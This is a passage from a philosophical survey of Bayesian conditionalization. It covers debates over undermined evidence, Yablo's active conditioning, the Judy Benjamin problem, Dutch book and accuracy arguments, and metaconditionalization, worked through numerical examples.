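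Rescorla argues that one can't state the restriction without mentioning causes, just by comparing her credences before and after. The die under the cup shows why. One onlooker hears "even", so she has credence 1/3 in a six. She then glimpses the die, which moves her to 1/2 for six and 1/4 each for two and four. Nothing is wrong with that change. Another onlooker hears "even", sees nothing, and moves from the same initial credences to the same final ones on a whim. Comparing the credences before and after therefore can't show that the first change is acceptable and the second isn't.

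This makes the rule only as clear as the notion of a cause. On some theories of causation, an event has very many causes, including the absence of things that would have prevented it. One cause of the onlooker's credences would then be that she did not swallow a pill that alters credences, and Rescorla's condition would never hold. He admits this and relies on more selective theories, which treat such absences as background conditions.

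Rescorla's rule covers mistaken certainties, as he thinks a norm for scientists must. He objects to avoiding such mistakes by conditioning only on propositions about one's own experience, where error seems less likely. People can be wrong about their experience too, he replies, and scientists treat ammeter readings and rates of illness as data, not their own sensations. The rule also does not apply when its condition fails, which he counts as an advantage. Someone may have been certain last year that she had granola for breakfast on a given day, and have since forgotten. Conditioning never lowers a credence from 1, so it could not have produced her present credence. But she has not broken the rule, because forgetting, not a new certainty, changed her credence.

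### Evidence that later loses its force

Jeffrey's rule takes the new credences over a partition as given, so a person who becomes more confident in Marxism after smelling strawberries can comply with it by treating her new credence in Marxism as the input. Weisberg uses this example in *Commutativity or Holism?* to argue that Bayesians need an account of which inputs an experience justifies. He also argues that no account will work if learning is always rigid and evidence can lose its force.

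In his main case, a person sees what looks like a red jellybean and then notices that the light in the room is tinted red. If her credence that the jellybean is red rose from 1/10 to 9/10 when she saw it, it should return to 1/10 when she notices the light. Before she looked, however, she thought that the colour of the light had nothing to do with the colour of the jellybean, so a tinted light was as probable given a red jellybean as given one of another colour. If seeing the jellybean changed only her credence in "red" and was rigid, those two conditional probabilities are still equal. Learning of the tint therefore leaves her credence at 9/10.

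The problem remains if she notices the light before the jellybean. If the order should make no difference to her final view of the jellybean's colour, a theorem that Carl Wagner proved in 2002 implies that seeing the jellybean must multiply the odds on red by the same factor in both cases. Raising her credence from 1/10 to 9/10 changes the odds from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. So even if she already knows about the light, a red appearance must raise her credence to 9/10.

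A natural reply is that she should condition on the proposition that the jellybean *looks* red. Weisberg answers that this proposition can lose its support too. She might seem to get a phone call from a neurology laboratory, telling her that she is a poor judge of her own colour experiences. If, before she saw the jellybean, such a call was irrelevant to how it looks, the same proof shows that it must still be irrelevant afterwards.

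Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence*, proposes a new rule for such cases. Sabeen is about to see a cube that is equally likely to be red or green. She has credence 0.9 that the lighting is normal and 0.1 that it is a trick light, which can make things look any colour. The cube looks red. According to Gallow, she has learned that *if* the lighting is normal her evidence is that the cube is red, and that if it is a trick light she has no evidence about the colour. She should therefore condition separately within each theory about the lighting and weight the results by her old credences in the theories:

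Q(red) = 1 × 0.9 + 1/2 × 0.1 = 0.95.

If she then learns that it is a trick light, only the second part applies and her credence in red goes back to 1/2, as it should.

Gallow warns against conditioning instead on "either the lighting isn't normal or the cube is red". That would rule out normal lighting with a green cube, which had probability 0.45, and raise Sabeen's credence in a trick light from 0.1 to 0.1/0.55, or 2/11. If the cube had looked green, conditioning on the corresponding proposition would have raised it by the same amount. Sabeen would therefore know before looking at the cube that she would become more suspicious of the light, whatever colour she saw.

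If the trick light is equally likely to make the cube look red or green, ordinary conditionalization on "the cube looks red" gives Gallow's numbers, as he acknowledges. The cube then has probability 1/2 of looking red. The probability that it is red and looks red is 0.475, with 0.45 from normal light and 0.025 from the trick light. Dividing by 1/2 gives a credence of 0.95 that the cube is red. If the trick light instead makes everything look red, a red appearance is certain in every state except normal lighting with a green cube. This is another case of coarsening at random, so the proposition that Gallow warns against is the right one to condition on, and 2/11 is the right credence in a trick light. The right response therefore depends on how likely the appearance was in each possible state, as it did with the host's choice of door.

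The basic form of Gallow's rule can't give this second answer, because it never changes the credences in the background theories. His second version weights each theory by how well it predicted the evidence on which the theories agree. *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* shows that both versions are special cases of Jeffrey's rule, applied to a partition whose members combine a theory about the lighting with the evidence one has if that theory is true.

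The same paper defends Jeffrey's rule. Rigidity preserves independence between a member of the partition and something outside it. Suppose Sabeen's partition instead consists of the four combinations of colour (red or green) and lighting (normal or trick), and her new credences are 0.9 for red in normal light, 0 for green in normal light and 0.05 for each colour under the trick light. Colour and lighting have then become correlated, so learning that the light is a trick light will undermine her belief that the colour is red. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, objects that Weisberg applied the rule to a partition for which rigidity clearly fails. Miller argues that conditionalization is only one part of the Bayesian story of perception and that the other part needn't preserve independence. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is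 a False Alarm*, also denies that there is a paradox.

These replies succeed as a defence of consistency but, as Weisberg anticipated, they leave Jeffrey's rule with little to determine. *Any* change of credence that doesn't raise a possibility from credence 0 fits the rule if the partition is fine enough, and Sabeen has already put the correlation between colour and lighting into the four input credences. In the lighting case, she can do better by conditioning on how the cube looks, since she has opinions about how trick lights work. The dispute is unavoidable only for someone who agrees with Weisberg's holist that *every* proposition learned from experience, even one about how things look, could later lose its support.

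### One unidentified coin

In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, the philosopher Stephen Yablo (2026) raises a different kind of problem for the rigid rule. He imagines that Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a coin. Let V be the proposition that all three coins land heads, and U the proposition that Al's or Betty's does. V has probability 1/8 and U has probability 3/4, so P(V given U) is 1/6.

Suppose that a curtain closes before Al's and Betty's coins land and that, by prior arrangement, a sign comes out if and only if at least one of them is heads. An onlooker who sees the sign should have credence 1/6 in V. Suppose instead that the curtain closes only on the right-hand side. The onlooker sees the left-hand coin land heads, but the coins look alike and she can't tell whether it is Al's or Betty's. She has again learned U, and she is still not certain that Al's coin landed heads or that Betty's did. But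 the hidden coin has an even chance of heads, and so does Cleo's, so her credence in V should be 1/4.

Yablo's diagnosis is that U can be true in different ways, because of Al's coin or because of Betty's. He calls the facts that make a proposition true its truthmakers. Conditioning on U raises the probability of each truthmaker in the same proportion, so the probability of heads for Al's coin goes from 1/2 to 2/3, and the probability of heads for both goes from 1/4 to 1/3. After the sighting, these probabilities should be 3/4 and 1/2. The two values for both coins landing heads, 1/3 and 1/2, are the two answers to the two-children puzzle.

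His replacement, *active conditioning*, is Jeffrey's rule applied to a particular partition. Its members are hypotheses about which of the relevant facts the experience put before the learner, described as fully as possible:

Q(V) = the sum, over each such x, of Q(she was shown exactly x) × P(V given that she was shown exactly x).

If she is shown the left-hand coin, her credence is 1/2 that she saw heads on Al's coin and 1/2 that she saw heads on Betty's. V has probability 1/4 in either case, so her credence in V is 1/4. If she is shown the sign, she learns only that at least one of the coins landed heads, and her credence in V is 1/6.

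Yablo also has the left-hand curtain close and reopen a moment later, again on a coin showing heads. The onlooker can't tell whether it is the same coin. If she gives a probability of 1/2 to its being the same one, the probability that both Al's and Betty's coins landed heads is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, and the probability of V is 3/8.

The orthodox reply is that the onlooker learned more than U and should have conditioned on all of it. Yablo anticipates this reply but finds it unhelpful. He thinks a proposition that captured the whole learning experience would be bafflingly complex, and he calls the claim that conditioning on it gives exactly the right credence "more of a wish list than a supportable hypothesis". A rule for deciding what to believe should not require settling on the answer first and then choosing evidence to fit it.

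The reply is better than Yablo allows for the single sighting. The onlooker learned that *the left-hand coin landed heads*, which Yablo says she definitely saw. This proposition has probability 1/2 and is true whenever V is. Since V has probability 1/8, its probability given the proposition is 1/8 divided by 1/2, or 1/4. The onlooker could have worked out this figure before the curtain moved, without an elaborate description of the theatre or a list of truthmakers.

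Yablo also objects to the requirement of total evidence itself. Suppose that the onlooker who saw the sign also knows that it is Tuesday, which is irrelevant to the coins. It follows that *either it is Tuesday or V is true*. If she leaves out the day but adds this consequence to U, her credence in V rises from 1/6 to 7/12, assuming each day of the week was equally likely beforehand. Yablo concludes that one can always find some relevant proposition that a person has left out, so no evidence is ever complete enough. But the problem comes from including the consequence while leaving out the day. If she conditions on U and the fact that it is Tuesday, her credence in V is 1/6, and adding the consequence changes nothing because that fact already implies it.

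His case is stronger where the onlooker can't say what she saw. With two sightings, her credence that they were of the same coin comes from how the coins looked and how long the curtain was shut, and she may be unable to express this as a proposition. Active conditioning is then sensible advice about where to apply Jeffrey's rule. She should put her uncertainty into what she saw and calculate from there how the coins landed. Gallow gives Sabeen the same advice.

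Active conditioning still requires a protocol. Suppose a stagehand looks at both coins and opens whichever side will show heads, choosing at random if both will. The onlooker again sees one unidentified coin showing heads. If only one coin is heads, he is sure to show it, and if both are, he shows each half the time. Given what she sees, the probability that both are heads is therefore 1/3, and the probability of V is 1/6. She can reach this by Yablo's formula only if she uses 1/6 rather than 1/4 for P(V given that she was shown Al's coin), and she can't know which value is correct without knowing about the stagehand.

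Yablo claims that two propositions that are true in exactly the same circumstances can support different conclusions. In a case he borrows from Stephan Krämer, a doctor says that your ankle is "sprained, or sprained and broken". This is true exactly when the ankle is sprained, so conditioning on it leaves the probability of a break unchanged, say at 1/2. Yablo thinks that the probability should rise, perhaps to 3/4, because a break is among the facts the doctor may have been responding to. It is reasonable to be more worried, but conditioning on the fact that the doctor said this explains the worry just as well. If she says it with probability x when a sprained ankle is also broken, and with probability y when it isn't, the probability of a break becomes x/(x + y), which is 3/4 if x is three times y. Yablo grants that a Bayesian could take this approach, but he dislikes treating utterances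 as the evidence when what matters is what they report.

### Judy Benjamin

In van Fraassen's Judy Benjamin problem, Judy is a lost soldier who begins with credence 1/2 that she is in Blue territory and 1/4 that she is in each of the two quarters of Red territory. Headquarters then tells her that, if she is in Red, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in one particular quarter. This message is not obviously a proposition about where she is. If x is her new credence in Blue, the message requires her to have credence 3/4 × (1 − x) in that Red quarter and 1/4 × (1 − x) in the other, but it doesn't fix x.

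One popular idea is that people should change their credences no more than the evidence requires. To apply it, one needs a measure of how far Q is from P, and the usual choice is *relative entropy*: for each possible state, multiply Q by the natural logarithm of Q/P, and add up the results. If the evidence consists of new credences over a partition, minimizing this quantity gives Jeffrey's rule, so it looks like the natural extension to other kinds of evidence. For Judy, the minimum comes where

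x/(1 − x) = 2 × (3/4)^(3/4) × (1/4)^(1/4) ≈ 1.14,

so her credence in Blue rises from 1/2 to about 0.533.

This is odd, because the officer told her only where in Red she would be *if* she were in Red. Her credence in Blue rises because an uneven split within Red adds to the relative entropy in proportion to her credence in Red, so she can lower the total by moving some credence to Blue. Odds of 3 to 1 on the other Red quarter would have had the same effect. Odds of 99 to 1 would raise her credence in Blue to 0.654, and only even odds would leave it at 1/2. So before the officer speaks, Judy knows that his odds can raise her credence in Blue but never lower it. If she expects anything but even odds, her credence in Blue should already be above 1/2, and then the same problem arises again.

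Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, point out that the distance measures in one family all give the same results as Jeffrey's rule on partitions but differ from one another in Judy's case. Some restriction to that family is sensible. In an example they report, someone who doesn't believe in ghosts minimizes the sum of squared differences instead. When a glimpse convinces her that a car she took to be red isn't, her credence in ghosts rises to about 1/2. From the family, they choose relative entropy with the roles of P and Q reversed, because they consider it the best guide to accurate credences. That measure is minimized at x = 1/2, so Judy's credence in Blue doesn't change.

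Their answer is the one most people want, but it doesn't fit with their treatment of certainty. If the officer says that she is *certainly* in one particular quarter if she is in Red, he has ruled out the other Red quarter, and they recommend conditioning on that, which raises the probability of Blue to 2/3. If he says instead that the odds are a million to one in favor of that quarter if she is in Red, Blue stays at 1/2. It would be strange if so small a difference in the message made so large a difference to the probability that she is in Blue.

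Others doubt that there is a single answer. *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin* defends only a rough estimate and argues that a precise solution is unlikely. Eva and colleagues mention a proposal by Huisman that Judy's credences should become indeterminate. Weisberg, following Grove and Halpern, suggests that she may have learned an ordinary proposition after all, about headquarters' credences or about objective chances.

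In *Judy Benjamin is a Sleeping Beauty* (2010), Bovens considered the extreme message, in which the chance of the named quarter, given Red, is 1. He argued that Judy's problem then has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a sleeper once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and she can't remember having woken before. He also argued that Judy's credence in Red should be 1/3. Bovens and José Luis Ferreira replied in *Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty* (2010) that this argument rests on the error Shafer had described, and that Judy should update on having received this message out of the many she might have received.

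Her new credence in Red should depend on how headquarters chooses what to tell her. Suppose that headquarters checks only whether she is in the second Red quarter, and would have told her if she was. The message "if you are in Red, you are in the first quarter" is then certain to be sent if she is anywhere else, so her credence in Red should fall to 1/3. Suppose instead that the officer knows where she is but never reveals whether she is in Red. He always sends a message of this form, naming her actual quarter if she is in Red and a Red quarter picked by coin toss if she is in Blue, much like the host in the Monty Hall problem. The message she received then has chance 1 if she is in the first Red quarter and 1/2 if she is in Blue, so her credence in Red should stay at 1/2.

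The original message works the same way. Let b be the chance of hearing it if she is in Blue, and r the average of its chances in the two Red quarters. Her credence in Blue should then be b/(b + r). If headquarters has a detector that identifies the right Red quarter three times in four, and gives a random reading for anyone in Blue, both b and r are 1/2 and her credence in Blue stays at 1/2. The relative-entropy answer is right only if she was about 14 percent more likely to hear the message in Blue than in Red. Nothing in the story suggests that the message was more likely in one than the other, which seems the best argument for leaving her credence in Blue at 1/2.

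### Hearing that one thing holds if another does

Ordinary conditional statements raise the same problem. Suppose someone trustworthy says "if A, then B" and means it without exception, which rules out A being true while B is false. If "A and not B" and "not A" both had some probability beforehand, conditioning on the statement lowers the probability of A, because it removes some of the ways for A to be true and none of the ways for it to be false. Igor Douven and his colleagues have argued that the probability of A often shouldn't fall.

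In one of their examples, Sarah and Marian plan to have drinks at a hotel, indoors if it rains. Marian calls the hotel and then tells Sarah that if it rains tomorrow, they can't have their drinks there. Sarah should not conclude that rain is less likely. Suppose she had credence 0.3 in rain and, independently, 0.1 that something would stop them from sitting indoors. If she just rules out "rain and drinks", she keeps all 0.7 for dry weather but only 0.03 of the 0.3 for rain, so after rescaling, her credence in rain falls to about 0.04. Eva and colleagues reply that she has also learned that something will stop them from sitting indoors. If she conditions on that as well, her credence in rain stays at 0.3.

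Eva and colleagues' reply to another example is less convincing. Harry is surprised to see his friend Sue buying a ski outfit. He knows she recently took an important exam, and he thinks it unlikely that she passed. Then a friend tells him that, if Sue passed, her father will take her skiing, and Harry now thinks it more likely that she passed. Eva and colleagues say that he should condition on both the outfit and the conditional, and that together they can raise his credence. But Harry had already seen the outfit when the friend spoke. Conditioning on the conditional at that point can only lower his credence that she passed, so on their account the outfit alone must have raised it above its final value, which doesn't happen in the story.

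The treatment they gave to Sarah also works better for Harry. He learned from his friend that Sue's father has promised her a trip as a reward for passing. Suppose that beforehand he gave this promise credence 0.01, whether or not she passed, and gave her a 0.2 chance of passing. Suppose also that she would buy the outfit with probability 0.9 if she had earned the trip and 0.05 otherwise. After seeing the outfit, he should be about 0.23 confident that she passed, and after also hearing of the promise, about 0.82.

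## The arguments for conditionalization and what they support

Judy Benjamin, Harry and the Monty Hall contestant all reach sensible credences by conditioning on the right proposition. This assumes that conditioning is the right response to what one has learned, as Ramsey did when he called the rule obvious. Philosophers have since argued for it in two main ways. The first argument is that a person who plans to respond in any other way is willing to make bets that together must lose her money. The second is that she must expect her plan to leave her credences less accurate than they could have been.

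### Three tickets and a sure loss

David Lewis wrote out the betting argument in a 1972 course handout. Paul Teller published the argument the next year with Lewis's permission, and Lewis (1999) printed the handout as *Why conditionalize?*. The argument takes a person's credence in a proposition, as de Finetti did, to be the price at which she will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the proposition is true. It also assumes that her price for a ticket is proportional to its prize.

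Suppose an agent's credence in U is 1/2 and her credence in V given U is 3/4, so her credence in "V and U" is 3/8. She will soon learn whether U is true, and she plans to have credence 1/2 in V if she learns that it is. A bookie knows her credences and her plan, but nothing she doesn't know. He sells her three tickets, each at a price she thinks fair.

| Ticket | Price | Pays if U is false | Pays if U and V are true | Pays if U is true and V is false |
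|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if U and V are both true | 3/8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3/4 if U is false | 3/8 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 if U is true | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The tickets cost her 7/8. If U is false, she collects 3/4 and loses 1/8. If U is true, her credence in V becomes 1/2, so she will sell the bookie a ticket on V for 1/2. Her own ticket on "U and V" pays her whatever she then owes him on V. The 1/2 from the sale and the 1/4 from the third ticket leave her with 3/4, so she loses 1/8 in this case too.

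The two tickets that cost 3/8 each together make up Ramsey's conditional bet on V, which costs 3/4, refunded if U is false. The third ticket only spreads the loss across both cases. Lewis's version leaves it out, so she breaks even if U is false and loses 1/4 if U is true. In both versions she loses because she pays 3/4 for a bet on V that stands only if U is true, then sells the same bet for 1/2 when U turns out to be true. If she had planned a credence above 3/4, the bookie would have made the opposite trades. Only a planned credence of exactly 3/4 gives him nothing to exploit. Brian Skyrms proved in 1987 that a person in this kind of situation who plans to conditionalize is safe from every such strategy.

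Philosophers call a set of bets like this a *Dutch book*. Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* gives an example showing that a guaranteed loss is not in itself a sign of irrationality. Someone with credence 0.6 in a proposition pays 0.60 for a ticket on it. Later, evidence lowers her credence to 0.4, and she pays 0.60 for a ticket on its negation. She has spent 1.20 on two tickets that together pay exactly 1, but she has done nothing foolish, because the evidence might have gone the other way. The bookie in Lewis's argument, by contrast, can work out beforehand a strategy that loses him no money however the evidence turns out.

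In *Against Conditionalization*, Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos (1989) object that a person who can do simple logic would notice that the package loses and refuse it, whatever her credences. They add that a sensible bettor wants some return for tying up her money, so her prices need not match her credences. Lewis had a reply to this sort of objection. He didn't think clever bookies were a real danger, and he took the loss only as a symptom that the person has "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction".

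This reply needs more support, because she holds the two opinions at different times. Two friends with credences 3/4 and 1/2 in V will also lose money between them to a clever bookie, and neither need be irrational. If the only problem were that she disagrees with her later self, it would be unclear why she must agree with that self any more than with a friend. The argument works better against her plan, which conflicts with her current opinions before she learns anything. Today she values the bet on V at 3/4 if U is true, but she also intends to sell it for 1/2 if U is true.

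The argument therefore doesn't apply to a person who has no plan. Lewis reports an objection, which he credits to a student and to the philosopher Gilbert Harman, that the bookie must know in advance whether her credence in V will be above or below 3/4. If she doesn't know this herself, he can exploit her only by knowing more than she does. Lewis answers that being unable to predict how an experience would change one's beliefs is a different kind of irrationality. By that standard almost everyone is irrational, since few people could say beforehand how a neighbour's remark would change their beliefs. It also seems wrong to criticize the onlooker on these grounds when she hears that a die has landed even and, on a whim, moves to credence 1/2 in a six. Her mistake was to follow a whim, and she would have been mistaken even if she could have predicted it.

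### The expected accuracy of a plan

In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) ask which way of updating a person can reasonably expect to have good results by purely epistemic standards. The usual standard is accuracy, or closeness to the truth. They compare plans that assign a set of credences to each *lesson*, meaning each proposition that might be the strongest one she learns.

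A convenient measure of error is the squared difference between her credence in V and the truth, which we met as a score in Monty Hall. Let r be P(V given U), and let x be the credence in V that she plans to have if she learns U. The states in which U is true contribute this much to her expected error:

P(U) × [r(1 − x)² + (1 − r)x²].

Multiplying out the bracket gives r − 2rx + x², which is the same as

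(x − r)² + r(1 − r).

Her plan cannot change r(1 − r), which comes from her uncertainty about V. The other term is 0 when x = r and positive otherwise, so the best credence to plan for is r, the old conditional probability. If the propositions she might learn exclude one another, she can choose x separately for each, and the best plan uses the old conditional probability every time. Planning for any other x after U adds P(U) × (x − r)² to her expected error. For the person with the three tickets, the increase is 1/2 × (1/4)², or 1/32.

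The Monty Hall scores match the formula. With a coin-flipping host, answering 1/2 instead of 1/3 raises the expected error from 2/9 to 1/4, a difference of 1/36, which equals (1/2 − 1/3)².

This result depends on how we measure error. Suppose we use the distance between the credence and the truth instead of its square. If r is 3/4, the expected error once U is true is 3/4 − x/2, which is smallest when x is 1, so the best plan would be to become certain of V. But on that measure, a person with credence 3/4 in V should want to become certain of it even if she has learned nothing. Greaves and Wallace's result requires a *strictly proper* measure, such as squared error. On such a measure, any coherent set of credences has a better expected accuracy, calculated from those credences, than any rival set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* derives the result for strictly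 proper measures in general.

In *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (2018), Briggs and Pettigrew strengthen the argument. They prove that if a person's plan departs from conditionalization, some other combination of present credences and plan is more accurate in total, whatever the truth turns out to be. So the objection to her plan no longer depends on what she expects.

The most accurate plan would be to become certain of every truth and of no falsehood. Greaves and Wallace exclude it because a person who followed it would be responding to information that she doesn't have. They therefore compare only plans that assign the same credences to any two states in which she learns the same thing. It matters a great deal which plans are excluded in this way.

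### When U can be true without being learned

Both arguments depend on the assumption that she learns U whenever U is true. The calculation of expected error counts the error of x in every state in which U is true, but she adopts x only in those in which she learns U. The betting argument depends on the assumption too. If U is true and she doesn't find out, her credence in V never becomes 1/2, so the bookie can't count on buying a ticket on V from her for 1/2. She has then paid 7/8 for a ticket that pays 1/4 and another that pays 1 if V is true. Her loss is no longer guaranteed, because she gains 3/8 if V is true and loses 5/8 if it isn't.

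*Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy* (Schoenfield 2017) splits the assumption into two conditions. The propositions the person might learn must form a partition, and she must be certain that whatever she learns is true. Schoenfield proves that both conditions hold exactly when the person is certain, of each proposition she might learn, that she will learn it if and only if it is true.

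Lewis assumed this. His list of lessons describes in full detail every course of experience that the person might have, and exactly one lesson comes true. This is also how he justified conditioning on one's *total* evidence. Suppose the roller of a die will announce whether the number is even or odd and also whether it is more than three. The bookie has to base his strategy on the full announcements. He can't base it on "even" alone, because the person's credence in a six will be 0 if she hears "even and not more than three" and 1/2 if she hears "even and more than three". He can't base it on "six" either, because he would have to see the die when she can't.

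Lewis was addressing a "severely idealized, superhuman subject" who never mistakes the evidence. For anyone else, the assumption is doubtful. In one of Schoenfield's examples, someone is about to turn on the radio and might learn that it is raining in Singapore. It could easily be raining there without her learning it. Perhaps she would really learn only that the radio is *reporting* rain, but the radio might be reporting rain while she hears only static. Perhaps she would learn instead that she has an experience as of hearing such a report. Even then, she might fail to notice features of her experience, such as the newsreader's British accent or a pause before "Singapore". To save the assumption, one would have to hold that people learn only about their own experience and never miss anything about it that they could have learned. Schoenfield thinks small children are a difficulty for this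 view, since they learn about the world and may not even have the concept of an experience.

If the lessons can overlap, the betting argument can count against conditionalization. Gallow imagines an experiment in which a participant will enter a room and learn either the colour or the shape of an object. The object is a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere. Suppose she gives each possibility credence 1/3. A friend who has already been in tells her truthfully what she might learn. If the friend says she will learn either "green" or "blue", and she learns "green", the betting argument requires her to have credence 1/2 in a green sphere. If the friend says "spherical" or "cubical", and she learns "spherical", it requires 1/2 again. But suppose the friend says she will learn either "green" or "spherical". If she conditionalizes, her credence in a green sphere will rise from 1/3 to 1/2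 whichever she learns. A bookie can buy a ticket on a green sphere from her for 1/3 before she goes in and sell her one for 1/2 afterwards, so she is certain to lose 1/6.

Gallow concludes that one can't hold both that rational people are never open to a sure loss and that the right response to a lesson depends only on one's old credences and the lesson. The betting argument needs the first principle, and conditionalization, as people usually understand it, includes the second. The bookie doesn't need to know more than the participant. The participant changes her credence when she learns "green", whether or not she can tell that this is all she has learned, and the bookie can be disposed to make his offer in exactly the same circumstances.

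This case has the same structure as Monty Hall, with the green sphere in place of the contestant's own door, and the natural remedy is the same. In practice, the participant would notice whether she had seen a colour or felt a shape. She would then learn either "I saw green" or "I felt a sphere", which do not overlap, and she could safely condition on whichever she learned. Gallow's conflict arises only if she can learn that the object is green and nothing more, not even that this is what she learned.

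Matthias Hild described the strange position such a person would be in. She can reason that her credence in a green sphere will be 1/2 after she visits the room, whatever she finds, and that she should therefore raise it to 1/2 now. But if she does, and gives the other two possibilities 1/4 each, conditionalizing will take her to 2/3 whatever she finds. If she moves to 2/3 now, conditionalizing will take her to 4/5. The odds double at every step, and she can stop only by becoming certain that the object is a green sphere or certain that it isn't. Her reasoning relies on a principle van Fraassen called Reflection, on which one's present credence should match the credence one expects to have later.

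### Conditioning on having learned U

The propositions that she might learn can overlap, but propositions about which of them she *learns* can't. A person who learns "green" and nothing stronger has not also learned "spherical" and nothing stronger. So "the strongest thing she learns is U₁", "the strongest thing she learns is U₂" and so on always form a partition, as long as we count learning nothing as one of the lessons. Schoenfield applies Greaves and Wallace's theorem to this partition. The plan with the best expected accuracy is then to respond to learning U with the old probabilities conditional on *learning U*:

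Q(V) = P(V given that she learns U).

Schoenfield calls this rule conditionalization*, and others call it auto-epistemic conditionalization or metaconditionalization. Hild derived the same rule from the betting argument in 1998. If the bookie's tickets depend on whether she learns U instead of on whether U is true, he can again guarantee her a loss unless her plan uses the probability of V given that she learns U. Schoenfield also credits Keith Hutchison with proposing the rule in 1999 to deal with other puzzles.

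The radio example shows how the two rules differ. Suppose that a listener gives rain in Singapore credence 1/2, and that half of all rain there comes in storms. When it rains, the news mentions it four times in five if there is a storm and one time in five if there isn't. Before she hears the news, her probability of a storm given rain is 1/2, but her probability of a storm given that she learns of rain is 4/5. Once she hears that it is raining, a credence of 4/5 in a storm has an expected squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.25 for a credence of 1/2.

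The rules also differ if the news doesn't mention rain. A person who has learned nothing and follows plain conditionalization keeps her credence of 1/2 in rain. But the probability that the news doesn't mention rain is 3/4, and the probability that it rains and the news doesn't mention it is 1/4, so the probability of rain given that she learns nothing is 1/3. If she keeps her credence at 1/2, a bookie can buy a ticket on rain from her for 1/2 before the news and sell it back to her afterwards, for 1 if the news mentions rain and for 1/2 if it doesn't. She loses 1/2 in the first case and breaks even in the second.

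Most people would say that such a listener *did* learn something, namely that the news didn't mention rain. If she always notices whether it did, the propositions she might learn are "the news mentioned rain" and "it didn't". These form a partition, so plain conditionalization gives the same answers as metaconditionalization. In many cases where the two rules seem to disagree, we have similarly described her evidence too weakly. Even where the propositions she might learn overlap, the rules agree about the weather, or the cars and goats, whenever coarsening at random holds. They would then differ only over propositions about what she has learned. If she follows metaconditionalization, she becomes certain that she learned U, but if she conditions on U itself, she may remain unsure that she learned it.

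Many philosophers think it can be rational to be unsure what one has learned, and they will want to resist the theorem. Schoenfield concludes only that if the rational way to update is the one with the best expected accuracy, then it is metaconditionalization, and a person who learns U must be certain that she learned it. Those who reject this demand for certainty must deny that the rational way to update is the one with the best expected accuracy, and so give up much of the programme that derives norms of belief from accuracy.

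Aaron Bronfman had suggested in 2014 that we could avoid this problem by comparing only the plans that a person can competently carry out. Someone who sometimes learns a thing without realizing it can't reliably condition on having learned it. Schoenfield replies that people are often wrong about what they can carry out. A parent may reasonably believe today that, whatever she sees, she will be certain that her child is the best player on the team. If we compare only the plans that she believes she can follow, then next week she *ought* to be certain of it, even if she has seen that the child is mediocre and is able to admit it. Schoenfield adds that, for an ideal reasoner, moving from U to "I learned U" is an operation on the proposition learned, just as conditioning on U is.

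Gallow objects that the rule contradicts its own description of the case. If it is rational for her to become certain that she learned U, then U was not the strongest proposition her experience entitled her to be certain of. Schoenfield answers by distinguishing two stages. A person first receives some information from the world and then works out its consequences, which may include new certainties that she did not receive directly. This removes the contradiction but does not explain why "I learned that it is raining" should count as a consequence of "it is raining".

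### Which plans must one carry out?

Zendejas Medina (2023), in *Just as Planned*, defends plain conditionalization by questioning a step that both arguments leave unstated, from having the best plan to carrying it out. Nobody thinks that a person must carry out every good plan whenever its condition holds. In his example, a poker player plans to raise if she has the best hand after the next card. The card gives her the best hand, but she can't see the others and has reason to think that somebody else's is better. She doesn't have to raise, because she hasn't *learned* that the condition of her plan holds.

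Zendejas Medina proposes that a person who learns U must carry out the best plan for U. She need not carry out the best plan for "I have learned U" unless she has also learned that she has learned U. Greaves and Wallace's reason for excluding omniscience supports him, since a person who has learned only U but conditions on having learned U is also responding to information that she doesn't have.

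Two new arguments follow, and neither assumes that the lessons form a partition. One compares plans for U by their expected accuracy in the states in which U is true. The calculation with x and r then applies unchanged, and conditionalizing is best. The other uses only practical choices. Take the person with P(V given U) = 3/4 who will have credence 1/2 in V after learning U, and suppose that someone will offer her a ticket on V for 1/2. Beforehand, she strictly prefers to buy it if U is true, because she expects to gain 1/4. After learning U, she doesn't mind whether she buys it. She has changed her mind about what to do if U is true, though all she has learned is that U is true. Zendejas Medina compares her to someone who decided that a raincoat would be better than an umbrella if it rained, but who then takes the umbrella because, she says, she has learned that it is raining. The first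 change of mind seems no more defensible than the second, and this is the most persuasive reason in the literature for keeping to the plan. He admits that he has no further argument for someone who doubts that anyone must stick to plans at all.

Zendejas Medina scores the plan for "it is raining" across every rainy state, including those in which the news never mentions rain and the listener never carries out the plan, so the score is not the accuracy she can expect from following it. He accepts this drawback and explains that he and Schoenfield are answering different questions. Schoenfield is looking for the best response to the fact that one has learned U, while he is looking for the best response to the fact that U is true. He thinks the second question is the one that matters for belief, because the evidence should support the conclusion, and "it is raining" does little to support "I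 have evidence about the weather".

His defence covers only people who learn U without learning that they have learned it. It doesn't justify the contestant who says 1/2, because she knows that the host opened door 3, and the best plan for that evidence gives door 1 a credence of 1/3.

### A good disposition and a bad plan

Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, doubts that plans are the right thing to defend. People make plans for themselves, and a good plan is one they can expect to turn out well when they carry it out. Horowitz argues that anyone who judges updating plans this way will move further and further from conditionalization.

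In her example, she is choosing a pet for her son, which will be a green lizard, a red salamander or a spotted salamander. You want a plan for what to believe about its colour if it is a salamander. You will carry out the plan only if you *learn* that it is a salamander, so you should ask how likely it is to be red given that you learn this, not just given that it is a salamander. This is metaconditionalization. You will also have carried out the plan only if you come to have the credence it recommends, so you should take that as given too. Finally, if the plan is rational, you should take it as given that your new credence is rational.

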